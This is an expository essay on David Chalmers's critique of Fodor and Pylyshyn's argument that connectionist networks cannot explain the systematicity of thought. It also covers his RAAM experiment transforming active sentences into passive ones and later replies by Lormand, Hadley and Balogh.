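# David Chalmers's "Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong": neural networks and the systematicity of thought

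## What Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988

*Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), by David Chalmers, is a short conference paper in the philosophy of cognitive science. It replies to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a long 1988 article by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain the ordinary fact that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. On their view, networks might still matter as the machinery in which the brain runs a different kind of system, one that applies rules to symbols. Chalmers thought the argument failed as written, and he trained a small network to show that there was an alternative.

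In the mid-1980s, neural networks were quickly gaining influence in psychology and artificial intelligence, and many researchers hoped they would replace theories that treat the mind as something like a conventional computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the question had been "substantially put to rest about thirty years ago", in favour of the computer theories. They agreed with their opponents that states of the mind represent the world. The two sides disagreed about how these representations are built and what processes act on them. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this the cognitive level and separated it from the question of what neurons do underneath.

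### Two kinds of machine

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit has a level of activation that changes as a function of the summed activity reaching it from other units, often with a threshold. The weight of a link determines how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. The weights are the network's only lasting memory, and the network learns when a training procedure adjusts them in response to feedback. Today's neural networks are of this kind.

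A classical architecture is a system that computes by applying rules to symbols according to their structure, as a logic program does. Fodor and Pylyshyn define it by two commitments. The first is that some representations are atomic and others are complex, with further symbols as parts, and that the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined fix the meaning of the whole (a compositional semantics). The second is that processes operate on symbols according to their form, so a rule applies to every symbol of a given shape, whatever the symbol is about. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this literally. If one symbol is part of another, some physical relation in the brain has to correspond to "part of" and be among the causes of what the person does.

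A classical system represents the sentence "John loves the girl" with a complex symbol that contains symbols for John, loving and the girl, each in its place. Swapping the symbols for John and the girl produces a representation of "the girl loves John". Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, calls a symbol like "girl" a classical constituent, because its meaning is part of the meaning of the complex symbol and it is present whenever the complex symbol is.

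A network can represent the same sentence in several ways. The crudest is to use a single unit to represent the whole thought that John loves the girl. No part of that unit means anything, and nothing connects it to the unit, if there is one, for the thought that the girl loves John. Or the network might have one unit each for John, loving and the girl, and activate all three. But as Chalmers points out, it would then represent "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" identically, since the same units are active in both cases.

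Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered some connectionists' suggestion of using separate units for John-as-agent and John-as-patient, and so on for everyone else. This distinguishes the two thoughts about John and the girl, but it doesn't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because both would activate exactly the same units. One could add more specific units, such as one for being the one who loves Mary, but the number of basic units would then grow to something like the number of sentences in the language. Also, because John-as-agent and John-as-patient are different units, a network could have one without the other.

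These examples are all localist, so one unit stands for one concept (or, in the crudest case, for one whole thought). In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, which also help represent other concepts. Eric Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, gives the example of a reading network in which the patterns for the words "run" and "ant" share some units. Much of what follows depends on how much this difference matters.

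### A network that infers A from "A and B"

The 1988 article centres on a deliberately trivial example. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network with a unit labelled "A&B" that has links to units labelled "A" and "B". Activity in the "A&B" unit causes activity in the "A" unit, and this counts as inferring A from "A and B". They compare this network with a classical machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P.

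Both devices get from "A and B" to A. On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A" as a part, but the "A&B" unit has no such part and is only connected to another unit. The labels on the units are there for the human reader, so erasing or swapping them would not affect how the network runs, while changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does.

The two machines differ when there is a second inference to draw. The tape machine can already infer "C" from "C&D", or the first of two long formulas from their conjunction, because these premises all have the form P&Q. The network needs new units and links for each new inference. One can just as easily build a network that infers P only from "P&Q&R" as one that also infers it from "P&Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn joke that one could just as well have a mind that simplified only the premises it had acquired on a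 Tuesday.

### The argument step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Thought is productive and systematic. It is productive in that there is no limit, in principle, to the number of different thoughts a person can have. It is systematic in that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have certain related ones: whoever can think aRb (a stands in relation R to b) can also think bRa.
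2. Classical systems explain this. Their complex symbols contain their parts, so a system that can build the symbol for aRb already has everything it needs to build the symbol for bRa.
3. Networks with one unit per concept do not explain it, because the presence of one unit implies nothing about the presence of another.
4. The same holds for networks with distributed representations.
5. So a network either fails to explain thought or implements a classical system, which means that it realizes a symbol system at a lower level and adds no rival theory of thought.

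Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted the traditional argument for productivity, which is that people cope better with long sentences when they have more time, or pencil and paper. This suggests that their limits lie in memory and attention rather than in their knowledge of the language. A classical machine fits that picture because one can give it more tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. But David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, had rejected the premise. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other sentences with repeated embedding are easy ("this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat..."), then set productivity aside to argue from something they thought nobody could deny.

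Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by contrasting knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone who memorizes a phrase book can learn any entry without learning the others, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Vocabulary is not systematic in this way, since a speaker can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim from language to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They also extend it to animals. If animal minds were unsystematic, there should be animals that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

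The claim that thought is systematic is hard to doubt for people and simple sentences, though Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly rely on the reader to agree. They cite one body of data, Steven Pinker's work on children, who apparently never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. They say openly that they are "prepared to bet" that the claim holds for animals too. They also grant that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. Their argument probably needs only widespread systematicity, which seems safe to assume.

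Step 2 also requires the shared parts to keep their meaning from one expression to another. Normally they do. "Brown" in "brown cow" means what it means elsewhere, so anything that is a brown cow is brown. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. They were arguing against Paul Smolensky, a connectionist who held that the representation of a concept such as coffee varies with its context.

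### From single units to patterns

Step 4 gets much less space than the others, and Chalmers singled it out as the weak one. In a footnote to the A&B example, Fodor and Pylyshyn write that "nothing relevant to this discussion is changed" if each labelled node is really a pattern over a cluster of units. Elsewhere in the article they give two reasons. First, a representation can be spread over many neurons and still have no meaningful parts, just as a single symbol in a computer's memory may be physically scattered. Second, even when the units of a pattern have their own meanings, they are not parts of the symbol in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". A network might represent "cup" by a set of features that includes "has a handle", but that feature belongs to the definition of a cup, as "unmarried" belongs to the definition of a bachelor.

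Lormand finds a fuller argument in the short footnote. If each circle in the same diagram stands for a group of units instead of a single unit, the presence of one group still doesn't guarantee that the network contains another. This seems right as long as the groups are separate. But if the patterns overlap, as they usually do in distributed networks, a network that can produce one pattern already has the units for the others, and the remaining question is whether it can be made to produce them.

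### What would count as an explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic. One could, they said, adopt a policy of building only networks that have a unit for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. But they objected that such a policy is a stipulation. People are systematic without anyone enforcing a policy, and a theory of the mind should contain a mechanism from which this follows. They thought classical architecture was the only known mechanism. This standard is demanding because a network that behaves systematically may still not explain why minds in general do. The later dispute over whether systematicity is a law starts from this demand for an explanation.

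Lormand discusses whether evolution could explain systematicity, using an imaginary insect that has just four thoughts: that warm food is near, that cold food is near, and the same for warm and cold water. Four innate units would be enough for these thoughts, and natural selection could explain why every such insect has all four. But people have enormous numbers of thoughts, and different people have different ones, so it is implausible that each is innate. Evolution would have to supply a general design that produces systematic thoughts, and we would still need to know what that design is.

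Another reply is that systematicity needs no explanation because it is part of what we mean by "thought". If someone could not think that the girl loves John, we would refuse to say that they could think that John loves the girl. Lormand answers that this only rewords the puzzle, since we would still have to ask why people have so many real thoughts and never have states that are just like thoughts except that the right related states are missing. Both answers seem fair against networks with one unit per thought, the kind Lormand is discussing here.

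Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models". They accepted that one can build a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of network units, except that any physical device has finite memory. They also remarked that the VAX, an ordinary computer of the time, is a network of threshold elements at the level of its circuits but still a symbol processor at the level where it represents anything.

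The dilemma in step 5 somewhat simplifies the list of options at the end of the article. Connectionists could insist that representations have no structure, or treat networks as implementations. They could also accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process, which would leave them, in the article's phrase, with "the can but not the opener". Or they could limit their claims to some parts of the mind, perhaps those that draw statistical inferences. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this last option was reasonable but modest, because they doubted that much of thinking is statistical.

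### Chalmers's three papers

Chalmers answered in three papers while he was at Indiana University. The first reports an experiment and appeared in *Connection Science* in 1990 as "Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations". The second, a conference paper published the same year in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, outlines that experiment and adds a logical criticism of the 1988 argument. The third, published in *Philosophical Psychology* in 1993, revises the conference paper and keeps both the outline and the criticism. Its additions include a reply to readers who understood the 1988 argument differently, a fuller account of distributed representation, and a section on whether systematicity is a law, which answers a 1990 paper by Fodor and Brian McLaughlin. Chalmers's own list, *all papers by date of writing*, dates the three papers to 1989, 1990 and 1992.

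Chalmers's main claims in these papers are the following:

- The 1988 argument makes no exception for networks that implement classical systems, so if it worked it would show that even they lack a compositional semantics, which is false.
- The mistake lies in the step from localist to distributed representation.
- A network can turn the representation of an active sentence into that of the matching passive sentence directly, without first extracting the words.
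- The possibility of wiring up an unsystematic network does not stop systematicity from being a law, since the same is true of the brain.
- Even if networks turned out to handle compositionality in the classical way, connectionism would not be a mere implementation of the classical theory of mind, because compositionality is only one aspect of the mind.

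## Chalmers's charge that the argument proves too much

Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a network can have a compositional semantics only if it implements a classical system. Chalmers calls this position consistent and sensible for a classicist, but he objects that their argument for it includes no exception for such networks.

The charge has four steps.

1. The 1988 argument has no "escape clause" for networks that implement classical systems.
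2. So if the argument is correct as it stands, no network has a compositional semantics.
3. But some networks do have one, namely those that implement classical systems.
4. So the argument is not correct as it stands.

Both sides accept step 3. Turing machines can support a compositional semantics, and Chalmers cites Franklin and Garzon's 1990 construction of a Turing machine from network units. He adds that the human brain is like a connectionist network in many ways and certainly supports compositional thought.

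Step 1 is more doubtful, because the 1988 article contains something like an exception. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that one can of course reconcile networks with structured representations by using the network to implement a Turing machine. They apparently deny that one can combine structured representations with a connectionist architecture "at the cognitive level". Chalmers would presumably answer that this restates their position without explaining why an argument that starts from single units, and then extends to patterns over many units, should not apply to implementations too.

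But the words "at the cognitive level" matter. Fodor and Pylyshyn define a theory as connectionist if the only basic relations it recognizes between representations are causal. In a network that implements a Turing machine, the units have only causal links, but some of the symbols they realize are also parts of others. The definition therefore excludes such an implementation, and "no network" in step 2 is too strong. This defence limits the argument to networks whose representations lack structure, so the argument can't by itself rule out networks whose patterns have some non-classical structure, which are the ones that interest Chalmers.

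In the 1990 version, Chalmers anticipates a defence of this sort, imagining supporters who insist that implementations are different because their symbols exist at a much higher level than the single unit and can combine there. He replies, "Congratulations! You have just discovered the power of distributed representation." This is partly fair, since the supporters have admitted that patterns can do what single units cannot. But it doesn't follow that patterns can do it in a non-classical way.

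### The argument in sets

Chalmers also states the charge with four sets:

- C is the set of all possible networks, together with all possible ways of assigning meanings to their states.
- L is the part of C with localist semantics.
- IMP is the part of C that implements classical systems.
- FP is the part of C whose semantics is not compositional.

Fodor and Pylyshyn want to show that FP = C − IMP, so that the networks without a compositional semantics are exactly the ones that don't implement a classical system. They first argue that L lies within FP, which Chalmers grants. They then argue that it makes no difference whether the semantics is localist or distributed. Since every network has one or the other, this would give FP = C. But the networks in IMP are in C and not in FP, so the extension to all distributed networks must be wrong. What remains is

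L ⊆ FP ⊆ C − IMP.

The lower bound comes from the argument about single units. The upper bound comes from the agreed fact that implementations have a compositional semantics, not from the 1988 argument. Every distributed network that isn't an implementation lies between the two bounds.

Chalmers writes that, as things stand, FP = L is just as likely as FP = C − IMP, though he expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two. The claim that they are equally likely seems too strong. A distributed network can lack a compositional semantics, for instance if it gives every sentence an arbitrary pattern of its own, and Chalmers says that the standard early networks lacked one. So FP is larger than L, though how much larger remains open.

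He illustrates the flaw with a mad scientist who "proves" that Earth is the only inhabited planet. She argues that the right chemicals could never come together and the necessary complexity could never arise, so life is impossible on every planet. When someone mentions Earth, she accepts the exception and claims to have shown that life can't have arisen anywhere else. If Mars turned out to be inhabited, she could exempt it too. When an exception comes from outside an argument, that is a sign that the argument is faulty.

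The scientist's conclusion may still be true. Earth may be the only inhabited planet, and implementations of classical systems may be the only networks with a compositional semantics. The refutation shows only that one step in the argument fails. Chalmers also says that any repair that exempts implementations will probably exempt many other networks too. He may be right if implementations get their compositional semantics from some more general property, but not if they get it from their classical constituents, because then the repair would exempt only implementations.

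### A reading with the exception built in

Some commentators read the 1988 article as an argument about all non-classical systems, and not about networks in particular. Chalmers added a reply to them in 1993. On their reading the argument goes:

- A system whose representations lack classical constituents cannot support a compositional semantics.
- Only classical systems have representations with classical constituents.
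- So no system can support a compositional semantics unless it implements a classical system.

This version does make an exception for networks that implement classical architectures. Chalmers objects that its premise about classical constituents assumes what connectionists deny, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's article gives the premise little support. He also thinks this reading makes their detailed discussion of networks redundant.

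The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that a compositional semantics doesn't require classical constituents. One of his illustrations, which Lormand mentions, is a scheme that turns formulas into single numbers. Suppose John is 2, loving is 3 and the girl is 4, and these numbers are used in word order as powers of the first three primes. "John loves the girl" becomes 2² × 3³ × 5⁴ = 67,500, and "the girl loves John" becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² = 10,800. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover the words and their order by factoring the number. Neither numeral contains the numeral for John or for the girl, yet the meaning of each number depends on the meanings of the words and their order. So if a compositional semantics requires only that kind of dependence, the premise is false. A classicist could still object that such codes are useless for thinking until one unpacks them, an objection that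 Chalmers's experiment addresses.

"Question-begging" may also be a little harsh. Fodor and Pylyshyn do support the premise, by arguing that shared parts would explain systematicity and that no other explanation seems to be available. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on which rival explanations they considered. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, Antony (1991) argues that the inference is invalid. Antony does think Fodor and Pylyshyn beg a question, but in defending a different claim, that classical and connectionist architectures are incompatible.

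The text seems to me to favour the commentators' reading. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe their purpose in the pages on networks as "merely expository", and they call much of that discussion a long digression to clear up misunderstandings. Their arguments for the classical view come in the next part of the article. So the discussion of networks can be useful even if it isn't the main argument, which Chalmers thinks it must be.

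### Fixed and movable representations

If the argument fails for implementations, they should have some property that localist networks lack. Chalmers thinks this property is movability. In a localist network, the representation of a concept is fixed in one location. It can't move to combine with others, so the network can only represent a combination by activating all the relevant units at once.

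In a network that implements a Turing machine, no square of the tape belongs to a particular concept. If the machine is working through a proof in logic, the same predicate will appear on different squares at different times, depending on the stage of the proof and the concepts next to it. The network's units mirror the tape, so no unit is permanently tied to the predicate. Chalmers argues that this is what allows implementations to have a compositional semantics, and that distributed networks can have the same property without being implementations.

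Smolensky's tensor products are the clearest case. The list (1, 0) can represent the girl and (0, 1) can represent John, leaving out "loves" because it adds the same thing to both sentences. Adding the two lists gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Smolensky's method also gives each role a list, say (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient. To represent the girl as agent, the method multiplies each number in her list by each number in the agent's list, which gives a two-by-two grid (a matrix) with one unit for each cell. It then does the same for John as patient and adds the two grids.

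| | The girl loves John | John loves the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tensor product, top row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tensor product, bottom row | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| With mixed roles, top row | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| With mixed roles, bottom row | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Unlike the plain sums, the tensor products differ. With the simple role lists, the girl activates the top left unit as agent and the top right unit as patient. This is movability in the strongest sense, because the same concept appears on entirely different units.

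The last two rows of the table use (0.6, 0.8) for the agent and (0.8, −0.6) for the patient. All four units are active in both sentences, and no unit stands for the girl as agent. The girl affects the same two units each time, but with different values. Chalmers says that this kind of movability is more common in networks. A concept is spread over the same units in many different ways, and the important point is that no fixed pattern always and only represents it. The information about roles is still there. Multiplying each row by the agent's list and adding up the results gives the agent. For "the girl loves John", the top row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which is (1, 0), the girl.

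With the simple role lists, the four units are the units for girl-as-agent, girl-as-patient and so on that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already rejected. John-as-agent and John-as-patient are now connected, because the same list for John goes into both products, so their objection that nothing connects the two no longer applies. Their other objection, about sentences with two clauses, still applies if agent and patient are the only roles. One can add roles for the clauses and multiply again, but with two-number lists this doubles the grid from four units to eight, and each further level of nesting doubles it again.

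Chalmers gives two other examples. In Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, a word affects the hidden units differently depending on its position, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce different patterns. In Pollack's RAAM, the network behind Chalmers's own experiment, the representation of a word depends on its place in the sentence's tree. Chalmers says that movability allows a compositional semantics but doesn't guarantee one. He also notes that distribution may not be necessary. A concept could occupy a single unit at a time but move between units, in which case the network would be neither localist in the usual sense nor strictly distributed.

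Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a concept must keep its meaning across contexts, or simple inferences about turtles and rabbits would break down. Lormand helps answer this apparent objection to movable representations by distinguishing a symbol that changes its meaning with context from a meaning that has different symbols in different contexts. The inference about turtles is unreliable if "slower than" changes its meaning, but it can still hold if one meaning has several patterns, as long as the system treats them as the same concept. In the tensor products, a fixed rule relates the patterns for the girl.

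### The argument in the footnote

Chalmers quotes Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 footnote on patterns of units and says it contains no argument. He accepts their other point, that a distributed representation can lack parts, but says they would need to show that it must lack them.

Lormand thinks this misreads Fodor and Pylyshyn. They are asking what would guarantee systematicity, so they only need to show that distribution doesn't provide it by itself. Lormand reads the footnote as being only about separate groups of units. On that reading, it doesn't imply that every network lacks structured representations, so it leaves room for implementations. Lormand concludes that Chalmers's refutation fails.

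But Lormand also thinks that the footnote doesn't do what Fodor and Pylyshyn need, because it doesn't cover patterns that overlap. In those cases, there is still no mechanism to ensure that a network that can produce one pattern can also produce the other. Lormand calls this a programming problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think that it has no general solution. The tensor products with mixed roles are an example of overlapping patterns, since both sentences use the same four units.

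Chalmers and Lormand disagree about what the footnote means but nearly agree about which networks the argument covers. Lormand's reading adds networks with separate groups of units to the part of the set FP that the argument covers. It does not settle the case of networks with overlapping patterns, which include most of the networks Chalmers has in mind. Lormand still believes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion holds, and defends it with other arguments.

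### Mere implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn ask why one shouldn't simply be a classicist if, as they conclude, networks can only handle compositionality in the classical way. Chalmers takes them to be offering connectionists a choice between ignoring compositionality, which leaves them with a defective theory of mind, and accepting it, which makes them implementers of the classical theory.

Chalmers answers with a parody set a few decades earlier. Two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, are puzzled by the new cognitive psychologists, who explain behaviour by internal representations. Conditioning is a fact, they say, and nothing in the cognitive models guarantees it. They conclude that the cognitivists must either ignore conditioning and have a defective theory of mind, or accept it and merely implement the behaviourist programme. A cognitivist would reply that a full theory must explain conditioning,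 and may do so in a way that looks behaviourist, but that conditioning is only one of the things it must explain. Chalmers says the same about compositionality. He lists perception, categorization, motor control, memory, similarity judgments, association and attention as areas where it seems relatively unimportant.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues that connectionism is nothing but implementation because it implements one part of the mind classically. It's less clear that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued this way. One option they left open was that networks explain some mental processes and not others. Their target was the claim that networks are a reasonable basis for modelling cognition in general, and a single important failure is enough to defeat that claim. *Systematicity redux*, a later restatement of the challenge, also keeps to whether connectionism offers an alternative to the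 language of thought, Fodor's name for a system of mental symbols with parts. Lormand points out that the language of thought hypothesis doesn't require such symbols in every faculty, and that smell and motor control could do without them. So the reply partly changes the question from whether networks offer a rival theory of thought to whether they offer a theory of the rest of the mind.

The word "mere" is also open to some doubt. Lormand distinguishes implementing a language of thought from implementing a classical model that people have already designed. A network could implement a language of thought in a new and interesting way. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves say that behaviour results from the interaction of symbol processing with the medium that carries it out, which suggests that a theory of the medium would explain part of what people do. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism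 Debate* (1998), a dissertation from the University of Western Ontario, argues that some networks can't be implementations of classical models unless one stretches the word "implementation" implausibly.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the mind works by inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn count perception and learning among the processes that plausibly involve it, and they think that an animal that can't represent bRa can't perceive it either. If they are right, perception does not belong on Chalmers's list. The parody can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much of perception and learning works by inference over structured representations.

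## The experiment: turning active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers's objection to the 1988 argument doesn't settle whether a network can do anything useful with non-classical structure. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that it can't, in reply to Smolensky's work on tensor products. As Chalmers reports their argument, a process can be sensitive to structure only if the symbols for the parts are explicitly present in the symbol for the whole, so structure that is only implicit in a pattern would not affect what the system does next.

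One reply is that Smolensky's and Pollack's networks both include a decoder, which takes the pattern for a whole sentence and returns the words. Decoding depends on the sentence's structure, so at least one process can use that structure. Chalmers accepts this reply but doesn't find it very interesting. If a network always had to unpack a sentence before doing anything with it, it would be a classical system with an unusual way of storing its symbols. He therefore set out to build a network that performs a holistic operation, transforming a whole encoded sentence in one pass without first extracting the words. The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John", and back again. He chose this task because it clearly depends on structure, and did not claim that people form passives this way.

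### Packing a sentence into thirteen numbers

The sentences use five names and five verbs. Any name can be the subject or the object, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences and 125 matching passives. Each word is coded as 13 numbers, two of them 1 and the rest 0. The first 1 marks the kind of word, and the second identifies the word within that kind. John and Michael are both names, so their codes have a 1 in the same position. An empty slot, "nil", is coded as 13 zeros.

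RAAM compresses three such codes into one. The network has 39 input units (three groups of 13), 13 hidden units and 39 output units. Back-propagation, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights until the output reproduces the input. The input reaches the output only through the 13 hidden units, so their activity must carry the information in all three codes. After training, the first half of the network encodes and the second half decodes. Because the hidden pattern is the same size as a word code, one can feed it back in as one of the three inputs to encode a tree inside a tree.

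An active sentence is a single triple, (John love Michael), and takes one pass. The passive sentence in Chalmers's diagram is a triple with two smaller triples inside it, (Michael (is love nil) (by John nil)), and takes three:

| Pass | Left input | Middle input | Right input | Hidden pattern stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is | love | nil | "is loved" |
| 2 | by | John | nil | "by John" |
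| 3 | Michael | pattern from pass 1 | pattern from pass 2 | the whole sentence |

To decode the sentence, one puts the final pattern on the hidden units. The decoder outputs the code for Michael and two other patterns, which are fed back through the decoder to give the remaining words.

The compression isn't severe, because thirteen units could distinguish 8,192 patterns even if each could only be on or off, and there are only 250 sentences. The harder question is whether the patterns are organized in a way another network can use.

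### Fifty out of fifty

Chalmers trained the RAAM on all 250 sentences until it could encode and decode each of them. He then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive. He used 75 of the 125 pairs for this training. For each of the other 50, he encoded the active sentence, passed the pattern through the second network and decoded the result with the RAAM. All 50 results were the correct passive sentences. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, was equally successful.

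Chalmers regards this as a direct counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, since the network used structure that was only implicit in the patterns. He also concludes that the network does not in any sense implement a classical procedure, which would have to extract "John" and "Michael" before moving them.

Chalmers trained the network on 75 of the 125 sentence pairs. If it had only memorized which passive goes with which active, like a lookup table, it should have done no better than chance on the other 50 sentences. Chalmers grants that it would be fair to suspect memorization if he had wired the network by hand or trained it on all 125 pairs.

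This rules out a table of whole sentences, but not a much smaller one. Any of five words can fill each of the three positions, so a network could learn 15 separate facts about what to do with each word in each position, and combine them. Each word occurs in each position in 25 of the 125 sentences, and a random choice of 75 will include about 15 of those. The chance that some word never appeared in some position during training is less than one in ten billion. Most pairs of words were familiar too, so the test sentences were new only as complete combinations. "John loves", for example, occurs with five different objects, and the chance that all five sentences landed in the test set is about 0.9 per cent.

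Even the smaller table would be somewhat systematic, since it treats the subject the same way whatever the verb and object are. But a classical rule for passives would apply immediately to a sixth name, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network could handle one.

The philosopher Robert Hadley raised an objection of this kind in 1994, in a review of six connectionist models that included Chalmers's. Hadley was looking for what he called strong systematicity, the ability to handle a word in a grammatical position it never occupied in training. None of the six models clearly showed it, in some cases because the training sentences had very probably put every word in every position. People seem to do this easily. Someone who learns a new name from "John met Zelda" can then say "Zelda met John".

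Chalmers says that the experiment is not a model of learning. People can form passives without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences, and he used training only to get a network that performs the operation. This answers complaints about the amount of training, but I don't think it answers Hadley's objection. Chalmers relies on generalization to new sentences to show that the finished network isn't a lookup table, so it matters to his argument how new those sentences were.

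### When the encoder hasn't seen the sentence

The 50 test sentences were new to the transformation network but not to the RAAM, which had trained on all 250. The RAAM could represent both "John loves Michael" and "Michael loves John" because it had trained on both. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation for this pairing, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of systematicity than it first appears.

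Chalmers's paper in *Connection Science* includes a harder run that addresses this. The RAAM trained on only 80 sentences and then had to encode and decode 80 new ones. It made mistakes on 13 of them and reproduced the rest correctly, a success rate of about 84 per cent. The errors in the resulting passives came from encoding and decoding, not from the transformation.

Later networks did better. Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reached 100 per cent accuracy on Chalmers's original set-up after training on only about 30 per cent of the sentences. They blame the earlier errors on the codes for the words, not the RAAM architecture. Their codes were distributed and captured different characteristics for different classes of word, such as nouns and verbs. Callan and Palmer-Brown had also reported 100 per cent accuracy in 1997,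 using a simplified RAAM that derives its encodings from a statistical analysis of the inputs instead of the usual training.

These results show that the original score could be improved. They also suggest that some of the systematicity may come from the person who designs the codes. If words of the same kind have similar codes, the network gets a strong hint about which words it can interchange. That may be legitimate, since people presumably also represent names as similar to one another, but a full explanation would have to include where such codes come from.

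Results are more mixed for the sequential RAAM, a variant that encodes a sentence as a string, adding one word at a time to a running pattern. *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1991) compared symbolic and network processing with a RAAM case study. A sequential RAAM trained on 100 short sentences correctly encoded and decoded 80 of 100 new ones. Another network was trained to turn sentences of the form "X chases Y" into "Y flees X". It correctly transformed all four test sentences from the RAAM's training and three of the four that were new to both networks, but each set is too small to establish much.

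A doctoral student later tried a sequential RAAM on Chalmers's sentences, with less success. The network never learned its 130 training sentences perfectly, even with 39 hidden units, three times as many as Chalmers used. The best version handled about 85 per cent of the training sentences and 87.5 per cent of the rest. It probably struggled partly because the first word of a passive sentence is compressed five times in a string but at most twice in Chalmers's trees. The transformation was again easier. In one case, a transformation network trained for longer added no errors to those the RAAM had already made.

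The student also proved that 20 hidden units are enough if the weights are set by hand, so the failure came from training rather than a lack of capacity. The hand-set solution divides the units into five groups of four and shifts every word along by one group whenever a new word arrives. Each word therefore sits in its own group of units, much as it would on a classical tape, which raises the question of what the trained networks were doing.

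### Whether the words were hidden at all

In 1994, Imre Balogh tested how Chalmers's RAAM stored sentences. He set the units in an encoded sentence to zero, one at a time, and checked what errors appeared when he decoded it. If every word were spread over all 13 units, zeroing any one of them should slightly damage the whole sentence. Balogh found that it mostly spoiled one word and left the others intact. Each position in the sentence had its own group of units, with some overlap between groups, and a separate unit encoded whether the sentence was active or passive. He could edit the sentences by changing the relevant units directly, much as one edits a string of symbols. He concluded that the transformation from active to passive was not holistic.

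If this is right, it weakens the reply to Fodor and McLaughlin more than it detracts from the network's performance. Fodor and McLaughlin said that a process can use structure only if the structure is explicit, and Balogh found structure that was fairly explicit. That structure may still not have been classical, because a classical symbol for John is the same wherever it occurs, whereas the units that carry John as subject may differ from those that carry him as object. In that case the RAAM would have learned something like the units for John-as-agent and John-as-patient that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered.

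Balogh's conclusion about the operation does not quite follow from his finding about the representation. If a holistic operation is one that acts on all the parts of a structure at once, without searching for any of them, then the transformation network performs one, because it processes all 13 units in parallel whether or not some of them belong to "John". A program reading an ordinary linked list, by contrast, has to step past the first three items to reach the fourth.

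But this defence makes holistic operations very common. Every network that passes activity from one layer to the next performs one on its input. So does a conventional parallel computer that rearranges a list by giving each item its own processor. Chalmers can still claim that his network produced the passive sentence in one pass, but that claim no longer separates networks from classical machines or shows that implicit structure can be used in processing. He needs the operation to take one pass and to act on patterns whose parts are not explicitly present.

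Balogh studied one small network on an easy task, which may have let the RAAM find a tidy solution. Lonnie Chrisman, who trained a related network in 1991 to translate simple English sentences into Spanish, also looked for single units that carried specific information. He found only a slight tendency for units to do this, limited to small groups of closely related sentences. So I would not generalize Balogh's finding to all RAAMs, but I would take it as a reason to inspect each network.

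### Is it only association?

Balogh thought the words were too visible in the patterns, while Lormand objects that if they really are hidden, the network can't reason with them.

Lormand imagines tiny clerks in the head who write sentences on blackboards. When the boards fill up, they store each sentence as a short abbreviation with no meaningful parts. They can still think if they expand the abbreviations before drawing conclusions. A general rule such as "if I want some X and there is some in Y, find Y" can then apply to coffee in a cup or tools in a shop, because the clerks can match X and Y to parts of the sentence. But this is still a classical system, with compact storage. If the clerks instead linked abbreviations directly to one another and never expanded them, they would need a separate link for every case, either learned from experience or built in, and would not know what to do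 in an unfamiliar situation. Lormand calls this purely associative inference and thinks it has no advantage over networks with one unit per thought.

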